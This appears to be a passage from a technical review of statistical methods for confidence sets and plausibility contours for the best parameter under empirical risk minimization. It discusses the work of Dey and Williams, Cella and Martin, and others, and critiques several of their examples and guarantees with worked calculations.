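If every parameter in A has a risk more than 2ε above the lowest, the near-minimizer set intersects A only when the uniform bound fails, so the plausibility of A is at most α. A region that contains θ₀ has a plausibility of at least 1 − α. If a region excludes θ₀ but includes some parameters with risk less than 2ε above the lowest, its plausibility can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

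Sampling plausibility also avoids the nesting that Dey and Williams object to in inverted confidence sets. For a fixed sample, each near-minimizer set contains those for smaller ε, but at a fixed ε, different samples can give sets in different places. For the fair coin, the possible sets are {0}, {1} and {0, 1}, and the first two are disjoint. Across repeated samples, a large region can therefore intersect near-minimizer sets that miss a smaller region inside it, even if one particular sample's set first reaches both regions at the same ε.

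Calculating a sampling plausibility requires knowing the distribution that produced the data, but anyone who knows that distribution can calculate the risks and find θ₀ without a belief function. The theorem is therefore useful mainly if one can estimate the plausibility from a single sample, which Dey and Williams do by bootstrapping.

### Ruling out settings of the LASSO

Dey and Williams illustrate the theorem with the LASSO, a form of linear regression that limits the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A small limit forces many coefficients to zero. Analysts usually choose the limit by cross-validation, trying several values and checking how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Dey and Williams ask whether sampling plausibility can narrow the search.

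The simulated data had 1,000 cases with ten explanatory variables. The outcome was a weighted sum of these variables plus noise, and the variables and noise were all uniform between −1 and 1. The absolute values of the true weights added up to about 3.34, so this was the best limit on that sum. The candidates included all sets of weights whose absolute values added up to at most 10.

For each limit t′, the region A contains every set of coefficients whose absolute values add up to t′ or less. The plausibility of A is the share of samples in which at least one member of A comes within ε of the lowest empirical risk. Dey and Williams estimated this share from 10,000 simulations. The plausibility was less than 0.95 for limits below about 1.3, so none of those limits can be the best one. They conclude that an analyst need only search limits from 1.3 to 10 instead of 0 to 10.

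The example shows what a sampling plausibility looks like. The simulations used the known process that generated the data, including its true coefficients, so an analyst with only one data set couldn't have produced the curve this way.

The uniform bound also fails in this example, because the formula that Dey and Williams print takes account of the size of the true coefficients but not of the candidates' coefficients, which can be much larger. With a true sum of 3.34, the formula implies that in 95% of samples every candidate's empirical risk is within about 0.56 of its risk. But for a candidate with one coefficient of 10 and nine zeros, the empirical risk has a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 across samples, so it differs from the candidate's risk by more than 0.56 in about half of them. A bound that held for all candidates would need an ε of at least about 3.5. The candidate with all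 coefficients equal to zero belongs to A for every limit t′, and its risk is at most about 1.1 above the lowest. With such a large ε, every limit would therefore have a plausibility of practically 1, and the analyst could not rule any of them out.

The conclusion about limits below 1.3 is still correct, because the theorem requires only coverage of θ₀, and uniform convergence is one way to ensure it. In this regression, the empirical risk of the true coefficients exceeds the minimum by more than about 0.006 in only 5% of samples, so any ε above 0.006 gives 95% coverage. Dey and Williams must have used a much larger value to get a cut-off as low as 1.3. Setting ε = 0.006 would rule out limits up to about 3.

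The gap between 0.006 and 3.5 shows how conservative a single uniform ε can be. It has to allow for the candidate whose risk is hardest to estimate, even if that candidate is far from the best. Coverage depends on the difference in empirical risk between θ₀ and its close competitors. These competitors make nearly the same predictions as θ₀, so their losses rise and fall with its losses from sample to sample, and the difference varies little. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives "local" inequalities that hold for all functions in a class at once but permit less error for functions that vary less. Applied to differences in loss, they allow a narrow margin near θ₀ and a wider one elsewhere. Dey and Williams acknowledge that their sets can be overly conservative and call for tighter bounds.

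### Polynomials of any degree

To show why they require uniform convergence, Dey and Williams return to the points scattered around the curve 3x², with no limit on the degree of the polynomial. Some polynomial always passes through all the points, so the lowest empirical risk is zero at every sample size. But the fitted polynomial's risk grows as data accumulate, from about 13 with three points to 2 × 10¹⁰ with fifteen, when its coefficients are between a million and a trillion in size. Since the fitted coefficients move ever further from the true ones, Dey and Williams conclude that no neighbourhood of fixed size around the estimate can keep covering θ₀, and that a confidence set centred at the estimate can't work without uniform convergence.

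That argument measures distance between coefficients, but the near-minimizer set depends on empirical risk. The noise in the example lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the curve 3x² has a squared error of at most 0.01 at every point, and its empirical risk is at most 0.01 above the lowest. With ε = 0.01, the near-minimizer set therefore contains θ₀ for every sample, whatever its size.

The guarantee about the set's size fails. The set also contains polynomials that pass through every data point but swing wildly in between, and some of these always have a risk above a million. The region of all polynomials with a risk above a million therefore has a sampling plausibility of 1 at any sample size.

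Low plausibility can still be informative. Let A be the region of straight lines. The best line has a risk of about 0.053, and with 100 points even the best-fitting line almost never has an empirical risk as low as 0.01. So the plausibility of A is close to zero, which correctly shows that the best polynomial is not a straight line. This example relies on a known limit on the noise instead of uniform convergence. An analyst who lacked such knowledge could not choose ε.

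Uniform convergence isn't necessary for good estimation either. *Distribution free M-estimation* (2025) gives an example in which minimizing the empirical risk over all candidates can fail at every sample size. If the minimization is instead restricted to a set of candidates that grows with the sample, the excess risk of the estimate tends to zero. For polynomials, a similar approach would be to let the maximum degree rise slowly as the sample grows.

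### Splitting the sample instead

Another way to avoid uniform convergence is to use different data for choosing an estimate and for testing it. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization*, compute an estimate θ̂₁ by any method from the first part of the sample. They then use the second part to compare every candidate with θ̂₁ and keep those whose empirical risk is at most that of θ̂₁ plus some allowance, which may be zero.

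The best parameter, θ₀, has risk no higher than that of θ̂₁. Because the second part of the data played no role in choosing θ̂₁, θ₀ is left out only if its comparison with θ̂₁ goes wrong, regardless of the number of other candidates. Let Δ be the excess risk of θ̂₁ divided by the standard deviation of the estimated difference in risk between θ̂₁ and θ₀. With independent observations and no allowance, the probability of missing θ₀ is at most the average of 1/(1 + Δ²). If Δ is always 3, this is 10%. A worse θ̂₁ makes coverage safer, because θ₀ is then more likely to have the lower estimated risk, but it also makes the confidence set larger.

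With a suitable allowance, the method reaches the chosen level of coverage in large samples, even when there are as many parameters as observations. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla don't claim a guarantee at a fixed sample size, which they say is generally impossible without strong restrictions on the distribution of the data. Dey and Williams describe their assumptions as weak, but the same limitation applies to their method. To choose ε for a given sample, the analyst must bound the sampling error, which usually requires knowing limits on the losses or on how much they vary.

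If several parameters tie for best, Takatsu and Kuchibhotla's set covers each of them with the stated probability but may miss different ones in different samples, whereas the near-minimizer set covers all of them together. Sample splitting doesn't solve the problem when polynomials of any degree are allowed, because some wild polynomials fit the second part of the data perfectly and so always stay in the set.

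## Estimating these plausibilities from a single sample

A sampling plausibility is a probability over repeated samples, but an analyst usually has only one sample. The obvious estimate of pl_ε(A) from that sample is 1 if the near-minimizer set intersects A and 0 otherwise. For the ten tosses with seven 1s, the set with ε = 0.7 contains both candidates, so the estimate is 1 for each.

Dey and Williams get a more graded answer from the bootstrap:

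1. Draw a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the observed data.
2. Find the lowest empirical risk on the new sample, first over A and then over all of Θ.
3. Count the new sample if these two numbers differ by at most ε, so that its near-minimizer set meets A.
4. Repeat this B times. The share of samples counted is the bootstrapped plausibility of A.

They reject the hypothesis "θ₀ lies in A" if this share is below 1 − α. The bootstrapped belief in A is 1 minus the bootstrapped plausibility of the region outside A.

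For the coin, each toss in a new sample is a 1 with probability 0.7. Candidate 0 has a bootstrapped plausibility of 0.851, the probability of fewer than nine 1s. This is below 0.95, so the test rejects the hypothesis that 0 is best. But a coin with p = 0.45, for which 0 is best, gives seven or more 1s in 10% of runs, so the test wrongly rejects 0 at twice its nominal 5% rate.

### When the bootstrap is reliable

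Dey and Williams prove that the test works in large samples under two extra conditions. The first is strong uniform convergence, which requires the bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk to hold both for samples from the population and for new samples drawn from any data set the population might produce. Binary classifiers with finite VC dimension meet this condition because their bound holds for every distribution.

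The second condition is that the region A contains every parameter whose risk is within some δ of the lowest. The proof treats the observed sample as if it were the population, which makes the estimate θ̂ the best parameter. By the theorem for sampling plausibility, any region that contains θ̂ then has a bootstrapped plausibility of at least 1 − α. A true hypothesis therefore has at least this plausibility whenever θ̂ lies in A. Containing θ₀ doesn't guarantee this, because θ̂ usually differs from θ₀. With probability at least 1 − α, the risk of θ̂ is at most ε above the lowest, so θ̂ lies in A once the sample is large enough that ε ≤ δ.

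This condition rules out hypotheses such as "the first two components of θ₀ are both zero", which Dey and Williams used to motivate their method. Parameters whose first two components are small but nonzero have almost the same risk as θ₀, so the region contains no such neighbourhood for any δ. Dey and Williams acknowledge that the test may be invalid at every sample size for regions this small. Even for larger regions, δ depends on the unknown risks, so an analyst can't tell whether the sample is large enough.

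The proof also shows that the bootstrap is unnecessary wherever the guarantee applies. A simpler rule is to reject A whenever θ̂ lies outside A. When ε ≤ δ, this rule also rejects a true hypothesis in at most a fraction α of samples. It rejects every hypothesis that the bootstrap test rejects, and possibly more.

When the sample is too small for the guarantee, the bootstrap test is more cautious than the simple rule, but it can still be wrong far too often. For example, suppose a coin that is very slightly more likely to land 0 is tossed many times, and ε is the smallest valid value at the 95% level. By a normal approximation, the bootstrap test wrongly rejects "0 is best" in about 38% of samples. The simple rule does so in about 50%, and a test that rejects only when the original near-minimizer set misses A does so in 2.5%. For any particular unfair coin, the bootstrap test's error rate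 falls towards zero with more tosses, but no single number of tosses is enough for every unfair coin.

Dey and Williams call 1 minus the bootstrapped plausibility an asymptotic p-value. The name is misleading because large values of this quantity count against a hypothesis, whereas for a p-value small ones do.

A limited number of resamples adds further error. For any γ between 0 and α, the estimate from B resamples falls more than γ below its long-run value with probability at most

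exp( −6Bγ² / (4γ + 3) ).

One can allow for this by lowering the rejection threshold to 1 − α − γ and accepting a slightly higher error rate. To stay at level α, one can instead use the larger ε for level α − γ and take at least (4γ + 3) log(1/γ) / (6γ²) resamples, which is about 3,050 for α = 0.05 and γ = 0.025.

### A nearly fair coin and a digit classifier

Dey and Williams tested the method on a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.499. Candidate 0 is best, but its risk is only 0.002 lower than that of candidate 1. They generated 1,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes and counted how often candidate 0 had an estimated plausibility of at least 0.95. Their theorem guarantees that this happens in 95% of data sets once there are 1,551,107 tosses. In the simulation, the share reached 95% with just over a tenth as many tosses.

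The share didn't rise steadily with the sample size. More tosses make the sample more representative, but they also reduce ε, which lowers the plausibility of both candidates.

The simulation shows that the theorem is very conservative, but it doesn't show that the method is useful, because with 1,551,107 tosses the more common outcome in the sample is the right answer about 99% of the time. The simulation also measured only how often the test keeps the true hypothesis, and a test that never rejects anything would always keep it.

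The second test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Dey and Williams trained a network with ten hidden units to tell even digits from odd ones. They limited the sum of the absolute values of its output weights to at most 5, and tested the hypothesis that the best limit is 0.25 or less. They limited themselves to 50 resamples. With so few, the lowest error rate that their theorem can guarantee is 0.242, with a rejection threshold of about 0.585. The estimated plausibility was 0.400, so they rejected the hypothesis.

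A test that may reject a true hypothesis 24% of the time provides weak evidence at best, though Dey and Williams call this strong evidence. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 1,400 resamples, each of which requires training the network with and without the tighter limit. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest empirical risk, which nobody can generally guarantee for a neural network.

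The value of ε depends on the size of the images and on a limit M on the hidden units' weights, but Dey and Williams report neither the scaling of the images nor M. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and M = 1, their formula gives an ε of about 1.6 for the 60,000 training images. The loss never exceeds 1, so every network would be in the near-minimizer set and every hypothesis would have plausibility 1. To get an ε of 0.400, they must have used a smaller M or rescaled the images.

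### A contour built from the excess empirical risk

Cella and Martin (2021), in *Direct and approximately valid probabilistic inference on a class of statistical functionals*, also use the bootstrap, but to calibrate a contour that depends on the observed data. They rank each parameter by its excess empirical risk,

T(θ) = R̂(θ) − R̂(θ̂),

which is zero at the estimate and grows as the fit gets worse. Let G be the distribution function of T(θ₀) over repeated samples. The contour is

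pl(θ) = 1 − G(T(θ)).

This is Martin's likelihood-based construction with empirical risk in place of the likelihood. If G were known, the contour would be valid at every sample size for the same reason, without assuming that any candidate is true.

G depends on the unknown population, so Cella and Martin estimate it with the bootstrap. For each bootstrap sample, they compute the empirical risk of the original estimate θ̂ minus the lowest empirical risk on that sample. The contour at θ is the share of bootstrap samples in which this difference is larger than T(θ).

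The earlier example with the wrong variance, where 100 observations average 5, shows how this helps. Under squared loss, T(θ) is (θ − 5)². The averages of the bootstrap samples vary around 5 with a standard deviation close to 0.2, so the contour is approximately

pl(θ) ≈ 2 · [1 − Φ(|θ − 5| / 0.2)].

The 95% set is about 5 ± 0.392, the same interval as the calibrated Gibbs posterior gave. The plausibility of θ = 4.804 is now 0.33, compared with 0.05 under the contour based on the wrong likelihood. No learning rate is needed, because multiplying the loss by a constant changes T in the same way in the data and in the bootstrap samples.

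The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Cella and Martin prove it on the condition that the bootstrap distribution function converges uniformly to G. It usually does when the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. In the normal example with only ten observations, coverage is below the nominal level, as it was with a bootstrapped learning rate.

Cella and Martin also simulated 1,000 data sets of 100 observations each from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Its quartiles still minimize a suitable risk. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals, with their average length in brackets.

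| Target | Excess-risk contour | Exact binomial method | Ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.95 (1.12) | 0.96 (1.23) | 0.96 (1.20) |
| Median | 0.95 (0.62) | 0.98 (0.69) | 0.96 (0.64) |
| Upper quartile | 0.93 (1.12) | 0.96 (1.25) | 0.94 (1.15) |

The contour gives the shortest intervals, but they are only a few percent shorter than those from the ordinary bootstrap. Its coverage for the upper quartile was 0.93 in 1,000 data sets, which is probably a little too low, since chance would rarely produce that figure if the true coverage were 0.95.

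The ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent in some problems, meaning that it never becomes accurate, however large the sample. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla point to a class of such problems, including some in classification, where the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2).

A valid contour for the best parameter may also not answer the question someone cares about. Cella and Martin fit a formula that predicts a patient's change in blood pressure from cholesterol, potassium and treatment. The best coefficients are meaningful to estimate even if the formula is wrong, but the average benefit of a treatment policy calculated from them is correct only if the formula gives the right average outcome for each kind of patient.

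### Comparing losses with an e-value

Generalized universal inference, which Dey and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a finite-sample guarantee by comparing losses on data not used in the estimate. It relies on e-values. An e-value for a hypothesis is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of a true hypothesis reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so a test at the 5% level can reject the hypothesis when its e-value is 20 or more.

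Split the sample into two parts, and compute an estimate θ̂₁ from the first. Let R̂₂ be the empirical risk on the second part, which has n₂ observations. For a learning rate ω, define

G(θ) = exp( ω n₂ [R̂₂(θ) − R̂₂(θ̂₁)] ).

G(θ) is large when θ fits the second part much worse than θ̂₁ does. The confidence set contains every θ with G(θ) below 1/α, or equivalently

R̂₂(θ) < R̂₂(θ̂₁) + log(1/α) / (ω n₂).

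The test of whether θ₀ lies in A rejects if the smallest G(θ) in A is at least 1/α. The method also fits the framework of belief and plausibility, with min(1, 1/G(θ)) as the contour. This contour equals 1 at θ̂₁ and is valid whenever G(θ₀) is an e-value.

G(θ₀) is an e-value under the strong central condition, which requires some ω̄ > 0 such that

E[ exp( −ω [L(θ, Z) − L(θ₀, Z)] ) ] ≤ 1 for every θ in Θ and every ω from 0 up to ω̄.

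With the first part of the data fixed, G(θ₀) is a product of n₂ independent factors, one for each observation in the second part. The condition ensures that each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the product does too. Each factor is a likelihood ratio with expected value 1 if the model is correct, the loss is log loss, and ω = 1. Larry Wasserman and colleagues used this fact in 2020 for universal inference, the original version of the method, which needs a correct likelihood.

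In the example with a true variance of 4, suppose the loss is half the squared error. If the data are normal, the condition holds for rates up to 1/4, which is also the rate that corrected the Gibbs posterior. If the analyst splits the 100 observations in half and the two averages differ by 0.4, a typical amount, the 95% interval extends 0.80 either side of the second half's average, about twice as far as the bootstrap interval. The interval's coverage over repeated samples is about 99.9%. A rate of about 0.9 would bring coverage down to 95%, but that is more than three times the largest rate the theorem allows.

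Another version removes the need to fix the sample size in advance. It predicts each observation with an estimate from the earlier ones:

G_n(θ) = exp( ω · Σ [L(θ, zᵢ) − L(θ̂ᵢ₋₁, zᵢ)] ),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n, θ̂ᵢ₋₁ uses only the first i − 1 observations, and θ̂₀ is a value chosen beforehand. Under the same condition, the error rate is at most α whatever rule the researcher uses to decide when to stop. The researcher may look at the data after every observation and stop once the result is significant. Dey and colleagues call this the online version, and the one with a single split the offline version. The online version requires a new estimate for every observation.

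### How demanding the condition is

Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability p below ½, and the candidates are the two possible predictions of a toss. The condition then holds for rates up to log((1 − p)/p), which is 0.20 for p = 0.45 but only 0.004 for p = 0.499. For a fair coin, no positive rate works, because the two predictions are equally good on average but have different losses on every toss. The near-minimizer set does not have this problem with ties.

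The condition can fail in the usual classification problems, where each mistake has a loss of 1, although Dey and colleagues state that it holds for any bounded loss on a convex parameter space, including these problems. Suppose a classifier puts cases above a threshold in one group and cases below it in the other, and the probability of belonging to the first group rises smoothly through ½ at the best threshold. Cases very close to that threshold are then almost equally likely to belong to either group, so comparing the best threshold with a slightly different one violates the condition at every positive rate.

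For squared loss, the guarantee of validity also requires the data's distribution to have tails that fall off quickly, or to meet some other restriction. The method may still be valid when this condition fails. In a test with ten observations from a heavy-tailed distribution that violates it, the new method still had reasonable coverage for the mean, while the ordinary bootstrap's coverage was far too low.

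An analyst who doesn't know ω̄ has to choose the rate from the data. Dey and colleagues do this by adapting Syring and Martin's bootstrap calibration of Gibbs posteriors, but they have not proved that the finite-sample guarantee still holds when the rate is chosen this way. In the normal example, the target rate under this calibration would be near 0.9 instead of 1/4, which would shorten the intervals but lose the proven margin of safety.

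### Results of the simulations

Dey and colleagues compared their offline intervals for the mean with a method by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that is provably valid under any stopping rule. With ten observations from a distribution between 0 and 1, that method returned the whole range. The offline intervals were shorter and had approximately the right coverage.

Another simulation imitated a researcher who collects data until reaching a significant result. The data came from two groups with means of 5 and 10 and a standard deviation of 100, and the target was 7.5, the threshold that best separates them. The researcher stopped once they rejected the hypothesis that the best threshold is 0. Standard confidence intervals covered 7.5 less often than their stated level, while the online sets covered it more often. This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because the strong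 central condition fails here for the reason given above.

A clustering simulation drew 100 points from three groups with probabilities 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. Bootstrap regions very often missed the centre of the rarest group. Offline sets with a fixed rate of 30 had about the right joint coverage for the three centres. The rarest group has no members in 37% of such samples, so any set with 95% coverage must often leave that centre almost unrestricted.

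Dey and colleagues also reanalysed Robert Millikan's 1913 measurements of the charge of the electron. In units of 10⁻²¹ coulombs, Millikan's estimate was 159.2 with a standard error of 0.07, but the true value is about 160.218. The offline set contains the true value at every confidence level above about 68%, and the online set at every level above about 56%. Dey and colleagues suggest that wider intervals might have helped later researchers reach the correct value sooner. But the new sets contain the true value because they are extremely wide. It is roughly 14 standard errors from the estimate, while an ordinary 68% interval extends only one standard error on each side. The new sets' guarantee also doesn't apply to these data, because Millikan left out some measurements as outliers.

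### Testing many hypotheses

E-values are easy to combine because the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other. *Multiple Testing in Generalized Universal Inference* (Dey, Martin and Williams, 2024) uses this to test hypotheses about several best parameters at once. It applies a procedure by Ruodu Wang and Ramdas that keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejected hypotheses that are true, at or below α. The procedure sorts the M e-values from largest to smallest and multiplies the m-th by m/M. It then finds the last product in the list that is at least 1/α and rejects the corresponding hypothesis and all those before it.

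In their example, they want to know whether a variable affects any part of an outcome's distribution. A variable can change the spread of the outcome without changing its median, so they test 49 quantiles from 0.02 to 0.98, each with its own loss function. With 50 observations and no real effect, the false discovery rate was 0.04, below the permitted 0.10.

To test whether any of the hypotheses is false, they multiply the e-values by m/M and then average them. The multiplication seems to be a mistake. A plain average has the same guarantee and is never smaller, so it would detect at least as many effects.

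### The three methods compared

The last row of the table gives approximate 95% sets for the mean in the example with 100 observations and a true variance of 4. The near-minimizer set needs a bounded parameter space because squared loss has no uniform limit on the error if θ can be any real number. Its entry therefore assumes that θ lies between 0 and 10, and it uses the smallest ε that works for this population.

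| | Bootstrapped sampling plausibility | Excess-risk contour | Generalized universal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dey and Williams | Cella and Martin | Dey and colleagues |
| What varies between samples | The near-minimizer set and the bootstrap estimate, but not the sampling plausibility itself | The contour | The e-value of each parameter |
| Main assumptions | Strong uniform convergence with a known limit; A contains a neighbourhood of θ₀ | The bootstrap distribution of the excess risk is accurate in large samples | Strong central condition; small enough learning rate |
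| Guarantee | Finite-sample for the near-minimizer set; for the bootstrap test, only once ε ≤ δ, with δ unknown | Large samples only | Finite-sample, and under any stopping rule for the online version; unproved if the data determine the rate |
| Size of the sets | Every member has a risk within 2ε of the lowest, with high probability | No general bound | Under further conditions, they exclude each parameter that is not best as the sample grows |
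| Computation | Two minimizations per resample, often with thousands of resamples | One minimization per resample, 500 in the examples | One estimate offline, n estimates online, plus any calibration |
| Set for the mean | 5 ± 3.0 | 5 ± 0.39 | Second half's average ± 0.80 |

### Newer confidence sets for the best parameter

Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2025) proposed sample-splitting sets that have the same form as the offline e-value set but a different allowance. Their allowance can be based on how much the difference in loss varies in the second part of the data, rather than on log(1/α)/(ωn₂), which avoids both the learning rate ω and the strong central condition.

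Their large-sample guarantee is also uniform, meaning that one sample size brings coverage close to the stated level for every population in a suitable class. The bootstrap test for nearly fair coins lacks this property.

Even with no allowance, their set covers the best parameter in at least about half of large samples. For a normal mean, the set is an interval centred on the second half's average and just wide enough to include the first half's average. It covers the mean in 65% of samples, whatever the variance. To reach 95%, one can divide the data into five groups, build such a set from each, and take the union. If each set misses with probability at most ½, all five miss with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. Seven groups are enough for 99%.

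Where standard methods work, these sets can be larger than the standard ones. They may also consist of several separate pieces. Swapping the two parts of the data and combining the results by majority vote recovers some of the lost precision.

Finite-sample guarantees are easier to obtain for narrower targets. *Finite sample valid confidence sets of mode* (2025) gives such a guarantee for the mode of a distribution. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) considers a finite number of fitting methods and builds sets that should contain all the nearly optimal ones. It measures each method by the average risk of several fitted models, each trained with a different part of the data left out. This average may differ from the risk of a model trained on the whole sample.

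## Choosing from a finite list of models

Sometimes the candidates are a short list of models, such as rival forecasts of inflation or different family trees for the same species. One can then give each model a posterior probability, give each a plausibility, or produce a set of models that should contain the best one. These answers can differ greatly when none of the listed models is true.

To get posterior probabilities, give each model k a prior probability π_k and its parameters a prior density π_k(θ). Then

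Pr(model k | z) is proportional to π_k · ∫ f_k(z; θ) π_k(θ) dθ.

The integral is the marginal likelihood, which averages the model's likelihood over its prior. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Flat priors over an unlimited range gave sensible intervals for a normal mean, but they don't work for comparing models. Multiplying such a prior by 10 leaves the posterior for θ unchanged, because the 10 cancels, but it makes the model's marginal likelihood 10 times larger.

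### Two coins that are equally wrong

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, toss a fair coin and compare two models, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and the other with 0.6. By symmetry, the two have the same risk under log loss. Each starts with a prior probability of ½. Neither has unknown parameters, so after x heads in n tosses the posterior odds are

Pr(0.6 | x) / Pr(0.4 | x) = 1.5^(2x − n).

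The exponent is the number of heads minus the number of tails. A posterior probability above 0.99 requires odds above 99 to 1, so the numbers of heads and tails must differ by more than log 99 / log 1.5 = 11.3. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, this difference has a standard deviation of √1000 = 31.6, so it usually exceeds 11.3 in size. Both posterior probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99 only if there are 495 to 505 heads, which happens in 27% of samples. In the other 73%, one model gets more than 0.99, although neither is better. This share rises to 91% with 10,000 tosses and 99% with a million.

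After a head, the log loss of model 0.4 is 0.405 (the logarithm of 1.5) higher than that of model 0.6, and after a tail it is 0.405 lower. With x heads in n tosses, the average difference is 0.405 · (2x − n)/n, with a standard error of about 0.405/√n. A 5% test rejects equal risks when this average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 469 heads or fewer, or 531 or more. A fair coin gives such a count in about 5% of samples, so the test keeps both models about 95% of the time.

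| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Posterior probability of 0.6 | Plausibility of 0.4 | Models the log-loss test keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 | both |
| 501 | 0.69 | below 10⁻⁹ | both |
| 506 | 0.992 | below 10⁻⁹ | both |
| 516 | over 0.99999 | below 10⁻¹² | both |
| 531 | over 0.99999 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.6 only |

The plausibilities come from the calibrated likelihood contour, with 0.4 and 0.6 as the only parameter values. They are even more misleading than the posterior. With 501 heads, model 0.6 fits slightly better and gets plausibility 1. The plausibility of 0.4 is the probability of getting 501 or more heads if 0.4 is true, which is less than one in a billion. For a fair coin, the contour practically rules out one of the models unless the sample has exactly 500 heads.

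Both calculations assume that one of the models generated the data. A count of 516 is 5.4 standard deviations below what model 0.6 predicts and 7.5 above what model 0.4 predicts. Both models fit very badly, but if one of them has to be true, it is almost certainly model 0.6. The log-loss test tests only which model has the lower risk.

The posterior can also favour the worse model. When Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth, model 0.6 still gets a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of samples of 1,000 tosses. This happens in more than 1% of samples at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. The posterior eventually favours the better model as the sample grows, but they write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable".

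### Evolutionary trees, economies and brains

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian analyses of DNA give such high probabilities to evolutionary trees. These analyses so often give a branch of a tree a probability of 100% that biologists commonly report only probabilities below that. Analyses of the same data under different assumptions can give conflicting trees, each with near-certain support.

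In one simulation, four species had all split from a common ancestor at once, so none of the three possible two-way branching trees was better than the others. Some DNA sites evolved faster than others, but the analysis assumed a single rate, which made all three trees equally wrong. The share of data sets in which one tree got more than 99% of the posterior probability rose from 8% for the shortest sequences to 97% for the longest. In another simulation, one tree was correct but had a very short internal branch. With 10,000 sites, the correct tree got less than 1% in a quarter of the data sets, and a wrong tree got more than 99% in about a sixth.

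This extreme pattern occurs only when the models are equally wrong in different ways. If two models make the same predictions at their best parameter values, the posterior probability of each varies from sample to sample without concentrating near 0 and 1 as the data grow.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) found similar instability in published research. One study had compared nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model and given one of them a probability of 0.99. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, one version got a probability above 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but which version it was varied among five. A brain-imaging study had put the probability that speech enters a network through one particular region at 1.00, yet some resamples conclusively supported another region.

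For linear regressions with known noise, they also derive how much the logarithm of the Bayes factor varies between samples. It varies more when the two models' best approximations are far apart, when each model has many parameters that the other lacks, and when the models assume too little noise. For the two coins, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.405 × 31.6 = 12.8, while a value of only 4.6 gives a posterior probability of 0.99 if the models start out equally probable.

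### A plausibility for every subset of variables

In regression, the list often consists of subsets of explanatory variables. With eight variables there are 2⁸ = 256 subsets. Choosing by likelihood alone would always favor the largest subset, because adding a variable never makes the fit worse.

Martin, Singer and Williams (2025), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*, add a penalty in the form of a prior contour. Their usual choice for a subset s with |s| variables is

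q(s) = e^(−γ|s|),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This contour stands for every prior under which the probability of having k or more variables is at most e^(−γk). It says nothing about which variables matter or how large their coefficients are, whereas a Bayesian would need a prior for both.

The method then follows the same two steps as Martin's earlier contour. It first ranks each subset by its penalized relative likelihood,

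ρ(z, s) = L(s) q(s) / max over r of L(r) q(r),

where L(s) is the highest likelihood that subset s can reach. The plausibility of s is the probability that the true subset would get a ranking as low as the one s got, calculated under whichever allowed prior and parameter values make it highest. The top-ranked subset has plausibility 1.

Martin and colleagues prove that, if the Gaussian model holds, the true subset gets a plausibility of α or less with probability at most α, under every prior that q allows. The subsets with plausibility above 0.05 therefore form a 95% confidence set at any sample size. This guarantee averages over the prior, so it is weaker than coverage for each possible truth. With γ = 2, the allowed priors give subsets of two or more variables a total probability of at most e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. A set that missed the truth whenever it had two or more variables could still satisfy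 the 95% guarantee. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that excluding complex subsets requires assuming that the truth is simple.

They checked the guarantee on 10,000 simulated data sets, each with 25 observations and three possible variables. They drew the number of active variables from the most spread-out prior that q allows with γ = 1, under which 63% of data sets have none. Coverage matched or exceeded the target at nearly all levels and otherwise fell slightly short, which they attribute to an approximation in the computation. Bayesian credible sets with the same prior on the number of variables, and standard vague priors on the coefficients, sometimes had coverage well below the target. The simulation did not include other selection methods, such as the LASSO.

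In data from 97 prostate cancer patients with eight clinical measures, the top-ranked subset contained tumour volume, prostate weight and spread to the seminal vesicles, matching the choice of earlier methods such as the LASSO. With γ = 2, the 95% set has nine subsets. All nine include tumour volume and spread, so the belief that both belong in the model is at least 0.95. The most plausible subset without prostate weight has plausibility 0.17, so the belief that weight belongs is 0.83. Lowering γ to 1.5 enlarges the set to 43 subsets. An analyst has to fix γ beforehand, since adjusting it until the results look reasonable would invalidate the guarantee.

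### Inference after choosing the variables

A researcher who has already picked a subset of variables may want to estimate their coefficients. Ordinary intervals cover the true coefficients less often than claimed, because the variables were chosen for looking important in the same data. To avoid this, Lin splits the sample in *Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (December 2025). The researcher selects variables by any method on the first part, then refits the regression on the second and turns each t-statistic into a contour. The resulting 95% interval is the usual t-interval from the second part.

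Lin states that the coverage is exact for every selector. That can hold for the original coefficients only if the selector hasn't dropped a relevant variable correlated with those it kept. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where x₁ and x₂ have equal variance and correlation 0.5. If the selector keeps only x₁, the refitted coefficient estimates 1.5 instead of 1. Lin's large-sample results do assume that the selector finds all the relevant variables.

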